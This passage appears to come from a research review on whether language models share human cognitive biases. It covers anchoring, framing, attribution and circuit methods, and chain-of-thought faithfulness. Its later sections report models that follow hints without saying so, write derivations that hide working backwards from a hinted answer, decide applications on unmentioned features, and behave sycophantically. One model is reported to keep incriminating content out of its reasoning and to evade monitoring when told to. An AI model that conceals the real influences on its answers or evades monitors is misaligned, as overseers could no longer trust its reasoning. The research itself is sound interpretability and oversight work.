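The argument from shared errors also depends on models making the same errors as people, which has become less common. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported in 2023 that ChatGPT made far fewer intuitive errors than earlier models on trick questions such as the bat-and-ball puzzle. Their result is now mainly of historical interest, and such errors have not declined steadily since then.

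*The Long Road to the Same Answer* covers six biases in seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each bias had five scenarios, and each scenario had a neutral version and one with a biasing cue. The models chose from a numbered scale of options, and the score was:

- bias = (average answer with the cue − average answer without it) ÷ (number of options − 1), with the sign set so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction.

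Anchoring scored +0.16. Framing, in which people's choices depend on whether a description mentions gains or losses, scored −0.34, so the wording affected the models in the opposite direction from people. Loss aversion scored −0.59, but results varied so much across its five scenarios that the average may not mean anything. Two other biases showed slight effects in the opposite direction from people, and the last was close to zero. With so few scenarios per bias, only the reversal of framing was statistically reliable.

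One possible reason for the reversals is that developers train models to give rational answers and the training overcorrects. The negative score for loss aversion is roughly what a program would get if it chose only by average winnings. Someone who knew only the human research would predict the wrong direction for the framing effect.

The study also tested a prediction based on dual-process theory, which holds that human biases such as anchoring and framing come from fast, intuitive thinking and that slower deliberation can correct them. If the reasoning that some models write before answering worked like human deliberation, those models should be less biased than similar models that answer directly. Their biases were instead slightly larger on average, by 0.03, though the difference could be due to chance. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias in any model either.

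This is only weak evidence against the comparison with human deliberation. Most of the models wrote about the same amount however much reasoning the researcher allowed, so the study provides little evidence about very long reasoning. And since paying people for accuracy didn't reduce their anchoring, a model that keeps anchoring while it reasons is not obviously different from a person.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* tests Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Its developer calls it a "System One" model, after the psychologists' name for fast, intuitive thinking, but the label doesn't predict its behaviour well. The test included nine trick questions of the kind that catch people who answer quickly. Jev answered each one 500 times and was right every time.

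Jev is too inconsistent on the conjunction fallacy, the error behind the Linda problem, to be described simply as having or lacking the human bias. It was right in all 500 attempts at a classic version of the problem and wrong in all 500 attempts at a rewritten version with the same logic. The researchers then wrote 30 more scenarios. Jev was always right on 11 of them, always wrong on 9, and wrong 54% of the time overall. It may have memorised the classic version, but the researchers say their results do not establish this.

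Jev's anchoring was real but small. When the irrelevant dice total rose from 3 to 9, the sentence implied by its answers rose by 0.3 months, compared with 2.5 months for legal professionals in the original experiment. Framing affected the probabilities Jev gave more than its choices, so a researcher who looked only at the choices would conclude that it was almost unaffected. Describing outcomes as losses moved just 3% of its answers towards the risky option, compared with a shift of 50 percentage points in people. But the probability Jev gave to the risky option rose by 34 points in the original problem, as the human bias would predict, and fell by 11 points in a rewritten one.

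### Evidence of a deeper likeness

Some evidence that models and people share a reasoning process goes beyond similar average results. When people judge whether an argument is logically valid, their belief in its conclusion sways them, which psychologists call a content effect. In *Language Models, Like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) found this effect in language models too, along with more detailed similarities. For example, the models' confidence in their answers was related to how long people took on the same problems.

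A model that had learned only how often people go wrong would not be expected to show that relationship, so it is better evidence of humanlike reasoning than a matching error rate. But believable statements are more common in text than unbelievable ones, so training to predict text could lead a model to favour them even if it doesn't reason as people do. The effect also varies between models. In the tests by Itzhak and colleagues, which score biases from −1 to 1, the finetuned T5 scored 0.50 for this bias on valid arguments, while the finetuned OLMo scored −0.32.

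Another approach is to look inside the models. Huang and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 questions along with advice either that a mental shortcut was reliable or that it could mislead. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside a network, to identify which advice the model had received. The probe was right 97.8% of the time on average, and they conclude that the models represent cognitive biases internally in a form that a simple classifier can detect.

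The probe may only be detecting a difference in wording between the two prompts, which a model could encode without being biased. In an earlier version of the experiment, only one of the prompts contained advice against bias, and the probe scored over 99%. Huang and colleagues realised that it was just detecting the advice, so they rewrote the prompts to match more closely. But the new prompts still have to differ in what they say about the shortcut.

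They also tried to reduce the biases by changing the network's internal numbers as it ran:

- new state = old state − α × v, where v is the average difference between the network's states under the two kinds of advice, and α sets the strength of the change.

Subtracting the directions taken from the advice cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. However, subtracting a random direction also reduced bias, and the directions from the advice did only 1.6% better. If almost any disturbance weakens a bias, weakening it is poor evidence that the researchers have found its mechanism.

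A probe trained on one of the two models did no better than chance on the other. Two networks can hold the same information in different formats, so this result is only weak evidence against a common mechanism. Huang and colleagues use "cognitive bias" only for behaviour that resembles human bias, and say that the underlying mechanisms differ fundamentally. Other researchers look for the specific components of a model that produce a bias, as Owusu and colleagues do for anchoring. Finding them would explain the model's bias, but showing that the bias arises the same way in people would require a comparably detailed account of the human brain.

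### Tests that can tell processes apart

Vision research ran into this problem earlier. Many scientists regard neural networks as the best available models of how people and monkeys recognise objects, largely because the networks predict brain recordings and human errors well. Bowers and colleagues object that the usual benchmarks average over all kinds of pictures, so they cannot show which visual features produce the match.

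A network's internal responses can resemble a brain's even when the two recognise objects differently. Dujmović and colleagues trained a network on photographs containing small patches of pixels whose position revealed the category, and the network learned to rely on the patches. Monkeys are not thought to recognise objects this way. Yet for some patch positions, the pattern of similarities among the network's internal responses matched recordings from monkeys' brains as well as an ordinary network's did.

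Bowers and colleagues recommend controlled experiments instead, like those on shape and texture. Researchers can apply the same approach to biases in at least three ways.

The simplest is to compare errors item by item. Two systems with the same process should fail on the same items, and not just equally often. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this. If two systems each classify 90% of pictures correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will still both be right or both be wrong on 82% of the pictures (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A standard statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

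- kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance), where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

According to Bowers and colleagues, a 2020 study that used this measure found agreement close to chance between people and a range of image classifiers, including one that ranked among the best for predicting human behaviour. Networks trained on far more pictures later agreed with people more. But on images reduced to their edges, which people recognise easily, agreement between people and the ten leading networks was only 0.17. Even a high score would not prove that people and networks share a process, since some pictures are hard for any system.

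Researchers can also change the order of the options. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* includes a choice between two safety programmes, one that removes a small risk completely and one that prevents more harm overall. People tend to favour complete removal, which is known as zero-risk bias. Jev picked the programme that prevented more harm 99.6% of the time when it was listed second, but only 65.6% of the time when it was listed first. A researcher who used only one order would have found either no zero-risk bias or a substantial one. People are sensitive to order too, so a useful test would give people and Jev the same items in both orders and see whether their answers shift in the same way.

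The most informative tests vary factors known to strengthen or weaken the human bias, because a good explanation of a bias should predict when it grows or shrinks. Bowers and colleagues give an example from vision. People find it harder to tell whether two short vertical lines are out of alignment when a square surrounds them. Adding more squares beside the first one makes the task easier again, apparently because people see the squares as a group, separate from the lines. Standard networks don't show this improvement, a difference that a test with only one square could not have revealed.

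Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, ran a test of this kind on language models, varying mental load. They recruited 1,648 people to chat with a program and then make a decision. Some had an easy conversation of yes-or-no questions, while others had to compare and remember several linked sets of figures.

The harder conversation strengthened some of people's biases. In a problem where the same risky outcomes could be described in two ways, the effect of the description rose from 0.21 to 0.73 (on a scale where 0 means the description made no difference). In a choice between driving and public transport, the effect of a message about sustainability rose from 0.23 to 0.57. But people's tendency to stick with the option the question presented as the current one did not change reliably.

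The models then received each participant's demographic details and conversation, and predicted what that person would choose. With a minimal instruction, GPT-4.1 correctly predicted a larger effect after the hard conversation in the risky problem, but its predicted effects were far too large (1.77 and 2.45). In the transport problem, it wrongly predicted a smaller effect after the hard conversation.

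Across all six problems, the correlation between load's effects on the human biases and on the predicted ones was 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and −0.77 for GPT-5. With only six problems, neither figure is statistically reliable. Telling GPT-4.1 to be highly susceptible to biases raised its correlation to 0.77, but the model then showed a bias in five of the six cases where people had shown none. The paper's abstract says that the models reproduced the human interaction between load and bias, which overstates these results.

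Predicting other people's choices is also a different task from making one's own. When Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' replies with random text, prediction accuracy hardly changed, so the models were probably not detecting signs that a particular person was struggling. A more direct test would have a model make its own decisions under an equivalent of mental load. It isn't clear what that would be, because a few numbers that would strain a person's memory stay in the model's prompt, available at every step.

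## Can a known bias show whether an explanation method finds the real cause?

Researchers can use a human bias to test an explanation method by comparing a model's answers to the same prompt with and without the biasing cue. If the cue changed the answer, the explanation should give the cue some weight.

This works even if the model doesn't reason like a person. The explanation should include the slot machine's 49 whether the model adjusted from the number, copied it, or did something with no human counterpart.

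The researcher has to measure the cue's effect, since most of the human biases in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* did not appear in models. Even anchoring seemed to weaken on all five of the study's anchoring questions when the prompt included an instruction to restate the anchor before answering, although five questions are too few to be sure.

The effect also varies between questions. When Owusu and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 a high number, its average answer rose on only 65 of the 100 questions. On the other 35, it would be false to say that the number had raised the answer, so a fair test of an explanation method uses only the questions where it did.

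Whether an explanation has to mention a cue also depends on what it explains. A cue can make a wrong answer more probable without changing the answer the model gives. In that case, an explanation of the probabilities has to mention the cue, but an explanation of the answer may not need to.

### Scoring the parts of a prompt

Valencia-Clavijo ran this kind of test on an attribution method, in a paper revised in November 2026. The six models were small; the largest was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each prompt had four parts: a scene in which something like a spinner produces a number, a question about whether the true figure is higher or lower than that number, a request for an estimate, and the number itself. Five questions were about the make-up of the United Nations, such as the percentage of members that are Asian. Each model answered them with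 anchors of 10 and 65, and again with other pairs of anchors 55 points apart. The original question about African countries was only a check, since it may have been in the models' training data.

The models did not write their answers. Valencia-Clavijo calculated how probable each model found every answer from 0% to 100%, and rescaled these 101 probabilities to add up to 1. The rest is an average:

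- estimate = sum of (each answer × its probability)
- shift = estimate with the high anchor − estimate with the low anchor

Across the six models, the estimate rose in 58 of 60 such comparisons, by 1.5 to 53 percentage points.

The explanation method was Banzhaf attribution, which originated in the study of voting power. It measures how much one part of the prompt changes a result when added to the other parts, averaged over every combination of them:

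- Banzhaf score = average of (result with the part − result without it), over all combinations of the other parts

The result here is the log-probability of an answer, the logarithm of its probability. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a more probable answer. In an invented example, a prompt has just two parts, an anchor and a question, and the answer's log-probability is −5 with neither part, −4 with the anchor alone, −3 with the question alone and −1.5 with both. Adding the anchor raises the result by 1 when the prompt is empty and by 1.5 when it already contains the question, so the anchor's score is the average, 1.25. With four parts there are only 16 possible prompts, so Valencia-Clavijo could run them all and calculate the scores exactly.

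The study then averaged the anchor's score over all 101 answers and compared the high anchor with the low one. If this average tracked behaviour, it would rise when the estimate rose. In 20 of the 60 comparisons, the average and the estimate moved in opposite directions, although in two of those the average barely changed. GPT-Neo-125M, one of the smallest models, accounted for eight of the 20. In the most extreme case, Llama 2's estimate of the share of UN members that belong to the EU rose from 31% to 84%, while the anchor's average score fell.

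This may not be a failure of the attribution method, because the average score and the estimate measure different things. Suppose the high anchor raises the log-probability of each of the 101 answers by 0.5, whatever else is in the prompt. The average score goes up by 0.5, but the estimate stays the same, because rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 cancels any change that all the answers share.

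The estimate can also move when the average change in log-probability is zero. Suppose the only possible answers are 20% and 60% and the model gives them equal probability, so its estimate is 40%. If the anchor raises the log-probability of 60% by 1 and lowers that of 20% by 1, the changes average to zero, but the estimate rises to about 55%. Someone who read only the average would conclude that the anchor had no effect, even though the scores for the individual answers were right.

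Another mismatch is that the estimate comes from the complete prompt, while the Banzhaf score also draws on prompts with parts missing. Removing the number leaves fragments such as "The spinner stopped at", and the score includes the model's response to these fragments. The study also had no control prompt that was complete but lacked an anchor. A closer test would have the method explain the estimate itself and would keep every sentence whole.

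Valencia-Clavijo also combines behaviour and attribution into a single "sensitivity score" that is higher when the two agree. This score is a poor guide to how strongly a model anchors, because GPT-Neo-125M gets a negative score even though its estimate rose with the high anchor in all ten comparisons.

### Tracing the anchor through the network

Owusu and colleagues looked for the anchor's effect inside the network. They tested Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to follow instructions.

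Their controls were stricter. Models read text in chunks called tokens. To keep the two prompts the same length, the researchers replaced each number with Xs that took up as many tokens as the number. Because order can sway a model, they repeated each question with the answers rearranged. The number of answers also made a difference. For the instruction-tuned Qwen, low and high anchors both had the expected effect on 2% of questions when there were two answers to choose from, compared with 66% when there were nine.

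To trace the effect, they needed to express it as a single number. They used logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities:

- m = logit of the correct answer − logit of the answer that matches the anchor
- change in m = m with the anchor − m with the control

A negative change in m means the anchor's answer has gained relative to the correct one. The average change was negative in all four models for both low and high anchors, ranging from −0.12 to −7.10. But m captures only part of the bias. The correlation between the fall in m and the shift in the model's average answer ranged from 0.18 to 0.75.

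The researchers then treated each network as a diagram of components (nodes) joined by connections (edges), and looked for a small circuit that carried the effect. They used attribution patching to estimate how much m would change if a single node or edge were given the activity it has under the other prompt. The estimate multiplies the difference in activity between the two prompts by m's sensitivity to that activity. Measuring each change directly is impractical in large models because they have too many edges to test one at a time.

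Node attribution patching (NAP) scores nodes, and edge attribution patching (EAP) scores edges. Sensitivity measured at a single point can be misleading, so versions with the suffix IG average it over several points between the two prompts.

To test a circuit, the researchers ran the control prompt but replaced all activity outside the circuit with activity from the anchored prompt. They then calculated how much of the control's m survived:

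- f(C) = (m(C) − m(empty)) ÷ (m(full) − m(empty))

m(full) is the value when the whole network keeps its control activity, and m(empty) is the value when none of it does, as when running the anchored prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit for the correct answer, 27 days, is higher than the logit for the anchor, 49, by 3 under the control and by 1 with the anchor. If keeping only one circuit's control activity gives a difference of 2.6, then f is (2.6 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.8, so keeping that activity prevents 80% of the anchor's effect on m.

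A bigger circuit usually recovers more. To compare methods fairly, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a set of standard tests for such methods, proposed measuring f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and taking the area under the resulting curve. Owusu and colleagues did the same:

| Method | What it scores | Area for high anchors, base Qwen | Range over all models and anchors |
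|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | nodes | 0.490 | 0.361–0.671 |
| NAP-IG | nodes | 0.657 | 0.602–0.714 |
| EAP | edges | 0.923 | 0.840–0.958 |
| EAP-IG | edges | 0.965 | 0.915–0.971 |

Edges did better than nodes every time. One likely reason is that a node includes all its connections, even those that don't carry the anchor's effect.

These areas make weak circuits look better than they are. The two largest circuit sizes are 50% and 100% of the network, and the calculation draws a straight line between them, so a circuit that recovered nothing at 50% would still score 0.25. The randomly chosen edges used for comparison scored between 0.25 and 0.33. The area can also be high when a small circuit recovers much less of the effect. For low anchors in the instruction-tuned Llama, EAP-IG had an area of 0.915, but the top 5% of its edges recovered only 41% of the effect.

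Low and high anchors seem to act through much the same connections. Within each model, about two thirds of the top 5% of edges were the same for both, and a ranking made for one kind of anchor scored at least 0.93 on the other. But in the instruction-tuned Llama, the top 5% of edges for high anchors recovered 81% of the low anchors' effect, about twice as much as the top 5% ranked for low anchors. So EAP-IG had not found the best 5% of edges for low anchors.

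Circuits transferred less reliably between the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model. For low anchors in the base Qwen, the top 5% of its own edges recovered 92% of the effect, while the top 5% of edges from the instruction-tuned version recovered 29%. An explanation of one version may therefore be little help in understanding another, even when both show the bias.

Research on other tasks gives more reasons to be cautious about f. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that a well-known circuit's score depended on what replaced the activity outside it and on whether the researchers replaced whole nodes or single edges. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing two settings of EAP-IG produced a circuit that barely overlapped with the typical one for the same task (0.086, where 1 means identical). *Many Circuits,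 One Mechanism* (2026) warns that average scores can hide failures on single inputs. The values of m in f are averages over all the questions, so a high score doesn't show that the circuit explains the 27-day answer in particular.

Owusu and colleagues know that the number caused the shift, but they have no independent record of how its effect travelled through the network. So although they can test whether protecting a circuit removes the effect, they cannot compare that circuit with the true one. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers who knew the true circuit could count how many of its edges a method had found and how many other edges it had wrongly included.

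### Does the cue have to be a human bias?

Any cue with a measured effect allows the same test. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) trained text classifiers on data with planted words that gave away the right label, so they knew which words the classifiers should be relying on. Some popular attribution methods did badly even with simple shortcuts, while one that other researchers had dismissed as too simplistic did very well on BERT, a Google language model.

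Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) planted no bias in *QUACKIE*. Their models decided whether a passage contained the answer to a question, so the researchers reasoned that the sentence containing the answer must be the most important. When they tested this on the models, deleting that sentence lowered the models' confidence far more than deleting the rest of the passage did.

Tests that don't involve a human bias can also show that EAP-IG is better than EAP. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on other tasks, using the top 5% of edges. EAP-IG recovered more than 30% of the model's behaviour in all 69 of its tests, and the median was 90%. EAP recovered less than 30% in 17 of its 59 tests.

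Human biases do have one clear advantage, since anchoring is a better test than the *QUACKIE* task of whether an explanation is faithful as well as plausible. In *QUACKIE*, the correct sentence is also the one a person would choose, so a method that merely highlights plausible text would do well. The same method would probably miss an irrelevant number from a slot machine, because most people would never think to mention it as a cause.

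It is harder to show that a method that finds planted cues also finds causes that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mistakes and other odd behaviour that turned up in ordinary use. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 explained a short program and gave the range of one function's output as 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, and in 1 of 30 when the names were "a" and "b".

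An AI agent found thousands of such behaviours and tested how edits to the prompts affected them. Some edits changed the behaviour a great deal and others hardly at all, so the researchers had a record of real and false causes. They then asked another AI model to predict whether a given edit would matter, sometimes with one of three tools that translate a network's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions, although the same kinds of tools had helped earlier studies uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

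The tools' output almost always mentioned both the thing being edited and the behaviour. But for the one tool that the researchers checked for causal claims, the output contained an explicit claim that one caused the other for just 0.6% of the edits that mattered. A method can therefore pick up a cue without identifying it as a cause, and still pass a test that only checks whether the cue appears in the explanation.

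This result doesn't cover tools that change the prompt or the network's activity, such as the circuit tests on anchoring. Karvonen and colleagues excluded them because such a tool could run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. Still, the result is the most direct evidence on whether success with planted causes carries over, and it is discouraging. They also cite a method for making models' written reasoning more faithful that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on a broader set of questions.

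### Models with a known mechanism

A test based on one cue can also miss false causes. It can catch a method that overlooks the anchor, but a method that gave weight to every word in the prompt would pass. To catch this error, researchers need to know which parts of the prompt had no effect. They can know this if they build the model's mechanism themselves.

*Tracr* (2023) is a tool that turns a short, readable program into a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The transformer follows the program exactly, but it looks very different from a network that has learned from data, and most of its internal numbers are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small, more realistic transformers to follow known circuits. During training, they replaced parts of a network's internal activity on one input with its activity on another. Replacing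 activity inside the circuit had to change the output as the program required, and replacing activity outside it had to leave the output unchanged.

On 16 of these models, EAP-IG identified the true edges about as well as ACDC, a method that tests edges by intervening on them. Plain EAP did poorly. This fits the ranking from the anchoring study, but EAP may have done poorly because it depends on gradients, a measure of sensitivity, and the special training made these unusually small. The models are also tiny, and each performs only one task.

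In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a real language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. The decisions followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of an explanation tool, and had to work out the rule.

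For models not trained to explain themselves, the agent predicted 75.0% of new decisions correctly with no tool and 79.7% with the best tool, a gradient-based attribution method called RelP. The agent's score for naming the right facts, which penalises both missed and wrongly included ones, improved more, from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. Circuit tracing, which is meant to map the computation inside the network, did not reliably improve either measure.

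Zhong and colleagues know exactly which facts decide the answer, but they don't claim that the network stores the rule in the form they wrote it. *Pando* therefore gives complete ground truth about which parts of the input decide the answer, while an anchoring experiment gives it for only one cue. Of these examples, only models like those in *Tracr* and *InterpBench* give ground truth about the steps inside the network.

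Training a behaviour into a model can also make that behaviour unusually easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training procedures adjusted so that versions of the same quirk showed up about equally often. How well the tools they tested detected the quirks still varied widely with the procedure. The quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed them into one of the model's original training stages, and harder still in many models that had learned them from another model's output. A tool's score on such a test may therefore depend on how the researchers trained the quirk into the model.

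Anchoring doesn't have this problem because nobody trained it into Qwen or Llama on purpose, so it usefully adds to tests on purpose-built models, which can also catch false causes. The edits Karvonen and colleagues tested have both advantages because they use unaltered models and include causes known to be false. They cost about $1–2 per behaviour with a leading model as the investigator, so researchers need to rely less on psychology for cues than they used to.

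### What remains unknown about the anchor

As with people, the experiments show that the number affected the answer, but not how. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, traced anchoring to the early layers of a network. Owusu and colleagues found it concentrated in earlier layers in Llama and in middle to late layers in Qwen. The two studies used different methods, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Even if they agreed on the location, we still wouldn't know what the network does with the number there.

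For instance, Owusu and colleagues always included the anchor among the nine possible answers. A model might choose the anchor, 49, more often because it tends to repeat numbers it has just read, or because reading 49 makes it more likely to choose any large answer. Either process would lower m, because m compares only the correct answer with the anchor's answer and ignores the other seven. A circuit could therefore have a perfect recovery score, and we still wouldn't know which process it carries out.

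Stopping the slot machine on a number that is not among the answers could help show whether a model only repeats numbers or has a shifted sense of size. A model that only repeats numbers would have no matching answer to choose, while one with a shifted sense of size would still favour the larger answers.

Until someone runs such a test, an explanation can pass the anchoring check and still be wrong. The check rules out explanations that leave out the slot machine, but it cannot distinguish "the model started from 49 and adjusted downwards" from "the model repeated a number from the prompt", because both name the right cue.

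## Do models say so when a bias has moved their answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If asked, most will also explain in words why they gave an answer, which is called a self-explanation. Researchers often assume these texts are accurate. Barez and colleagues used an AI model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and they estimate that the central claims of 217 depended on the chain of thought being a true record of how the model worked.

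A planted cue can test such a text just as it tests a heat map or a circuit. If the slot machine's 49 changed the model's answer, the text should mention that number.

### Counting the mentions

Only the answers that the cue changed count towards the measure:

- mention rate = changed answers whose text names the cue ÷ all changed answers

Suppose an irrelevant number changes a model's answer on 40 of 100 questions, and the model's explanation names the number as an influence in 10 of those 40 cases. The mention rate is 25%. The number made no difference on the other 60 questions, so an explanation that omits it there is correct and one that gives it as the reason is false. Including those 60 questions could distort the rate in either direction. It falls to 10% if none of their explanations mentions the number, and rises to 60% if 50 of them mention it in passing.

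Models sometimes mention things that had no effect on their answers. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), researchers raised a probability stated in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged the increase in at least 92% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Making a model restate the anchor, as *The Long Road to the Same Answer* did, would also make mentions a poor measure of influence, because the number would appear in the text whether or not it affected the answer.

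### From hidden patterns to open hints

Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran the best-known early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their cues was to put the correct option in the same position, such as B, in all of the prompt's worked examples. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern, and they included detailed arguments for the wrong answers it led to.

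*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to reason at length before answering, using six kinds of hint. Some were social, such as a user saying they think the answer is C. Others put the answer in the question's metadata or in what looked like leaked grading code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. People often fail to report such influences too, so these figures don't show that models are worse than people.

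A chain of thought can also be false, not just incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation that went through the value 0.8 and ended at 4. Researchers traced the computation inside the network and found that the model had worked backwards from the 4 and produced the 0.8 to reach it.

### Newer models

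Anthropic's documentation for several recent models says that tests like these no longer work, because the models have largely stopped using the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. It reports a rerun of Chen and colleagues' experiment on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, all of which still followed some wrong hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, chose a wrong option marked with a black square on 24% of the questions where it could have done so.

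In the rerun, the researchers counted a hint as acknowledged only if the reasoning mentioned it and relied on it to reach the answer. By that standard, all thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points (about 21 if a mention alone was enough). Part of this gap came from answers that the hint hadn't changed. They counted a correct hint only on questions that the model had first got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second try without help. Leaving out questions where that happened reduced the gap to 19 points.

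The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them, whereas GPT-5 mentioned them fairly reliably. But OpenAI releases only summaries of its models' reasoning, so the full text may have mentioned some hints that the summaries left out.

The rerun also failed to reproduce the published results for DeepSeek-R1. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged R1's reasoning, the count of acknowledged hints was much higher than Chen and colleagues had reported. Claude 3 Opus, which is nearer in time to the original study, produced a count close to theirs on the same texts. Mention rates from studies that used different judges are therefore hard to compare.

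Disclosure also depends on where the cue appears. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions along with evidence of which side the user preferred. They checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to that preference, which is a stricter standard than a mention. Every model met this standard less often when the evidence came through a tool, such as one that fetches emails, than when the same words were in the user's message. Every model also met it less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it.

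The difference between messages and tools was largest in OLMo 3.1-32B, at 77 percentage points. But OLMo's answers seldom followed the preference when it came through a tool, so there was little for its reasoning to leave out. To take this into account, the researchers also calculated:

- unstated influence = share of all answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

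The models did 3 to 21 points worse on this measure with tools than without them. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

A model may need to write out its working to use some hints, such as a calculation whose result is the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with coded hints and found that they tended to write out their use of the hint even when they could have decoded it silently. The researchers suspect that training reinforces this habit, and warn that it could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

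OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show how often Astra would mention an ordinary hint.

### Biases that nobody planted

All these experiments test cues that a researcher chose in advance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automatic search for influences that nobody had listed. They applied it to decisions about whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student.

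To start the search, a language model reads 30 of the applications and proposes features that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's gender or the tone of the writing. It doesn't see any of the tested model's decisions. For each feature, a model then writes two versions of an application, one that emphasises the feature and one that plays it down or removes it. Another model discards features whose edits also change something else. This step eliminated 42% of the proposed features.

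The tested model decides on both versions. The researchers use only the pairs where the two decisions differ, and compare how many flipped in each direction. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if the feature made no difference. Testing many features at the usual 5% threshold would produce some false alarms, so the researchers divide the threshold by the number of features.

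Finally, a model checks whether the reasoning behind each flipped decision cites the feature. If 30% or less of the flipped decisions cite it, the feature counts as an unmentioned bias. Dismissing the feature as irrelevant still counts as citing it.

The researchers ran the search on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. In hiring, it found that five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, without mentioning either influence. Earlier researchers had found both biases by hand, using the same set of résumés. The search also found unmentioned biases that the earlier work had not covered. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish-speaking applicants, although the job description didn't ask for any language, and two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. The effects were small, at most 6 percentage points. Arcuschin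 and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic influence, and leave open whether each one is unfair.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it mentioned religion in its reasoning in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

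The 12.4% may understate how often the reasoning mentioned religion when religion changed the answer, because religion did not necessarily cause every flip. The size of the effect and its statistical significance imply roughly 350 flips, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If the 130 were due to chance, a similar number of the 220 probably were too, which leaves about 90 that religion decided. The reasoning cited religion in about 44 of the 350 flips. Even if all 44 were among those 90, the reasoning would still have left religion out of about half of them.

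To test the search, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply certain biases, secretly in 40 cases and openly in another 40. The search found 34 of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. A model can avoid being flagged by discussing its biases. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast had no unmentioned bias in admissions, largely because its reasoning mentioned applicants' demographics so often.

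The search did not use a list of biases from psychology, so researchers can find cues that models leave out of their explanations without running human experiments. Human ideas still enter indirectly, because the model that proposes the features was trained on human writing. That model can also miss influences that seem too irrelevant to propose, such as a stray number, which psychologists already know to test.

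### When reasoning helps and still hides the cue

Writing out the reasoning can weaken a cue's effect. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up its own answer for one that a user or authority prefers. They asked six older models questions with and without a wrong suggestion, and with and without step-by-step reasoning.

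When Qwen 2.5 had originally answered correctly, a suggestion attributed to a Stanford professor made it switch to the suggested answer 84% of the time without reasoning and 21% of the time with reasoning. Reasoning also lowered the rate for four other models, but raised it from 16% to 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the paper's statement that reasoning reduces sycophancy "across all settings" is too strong.

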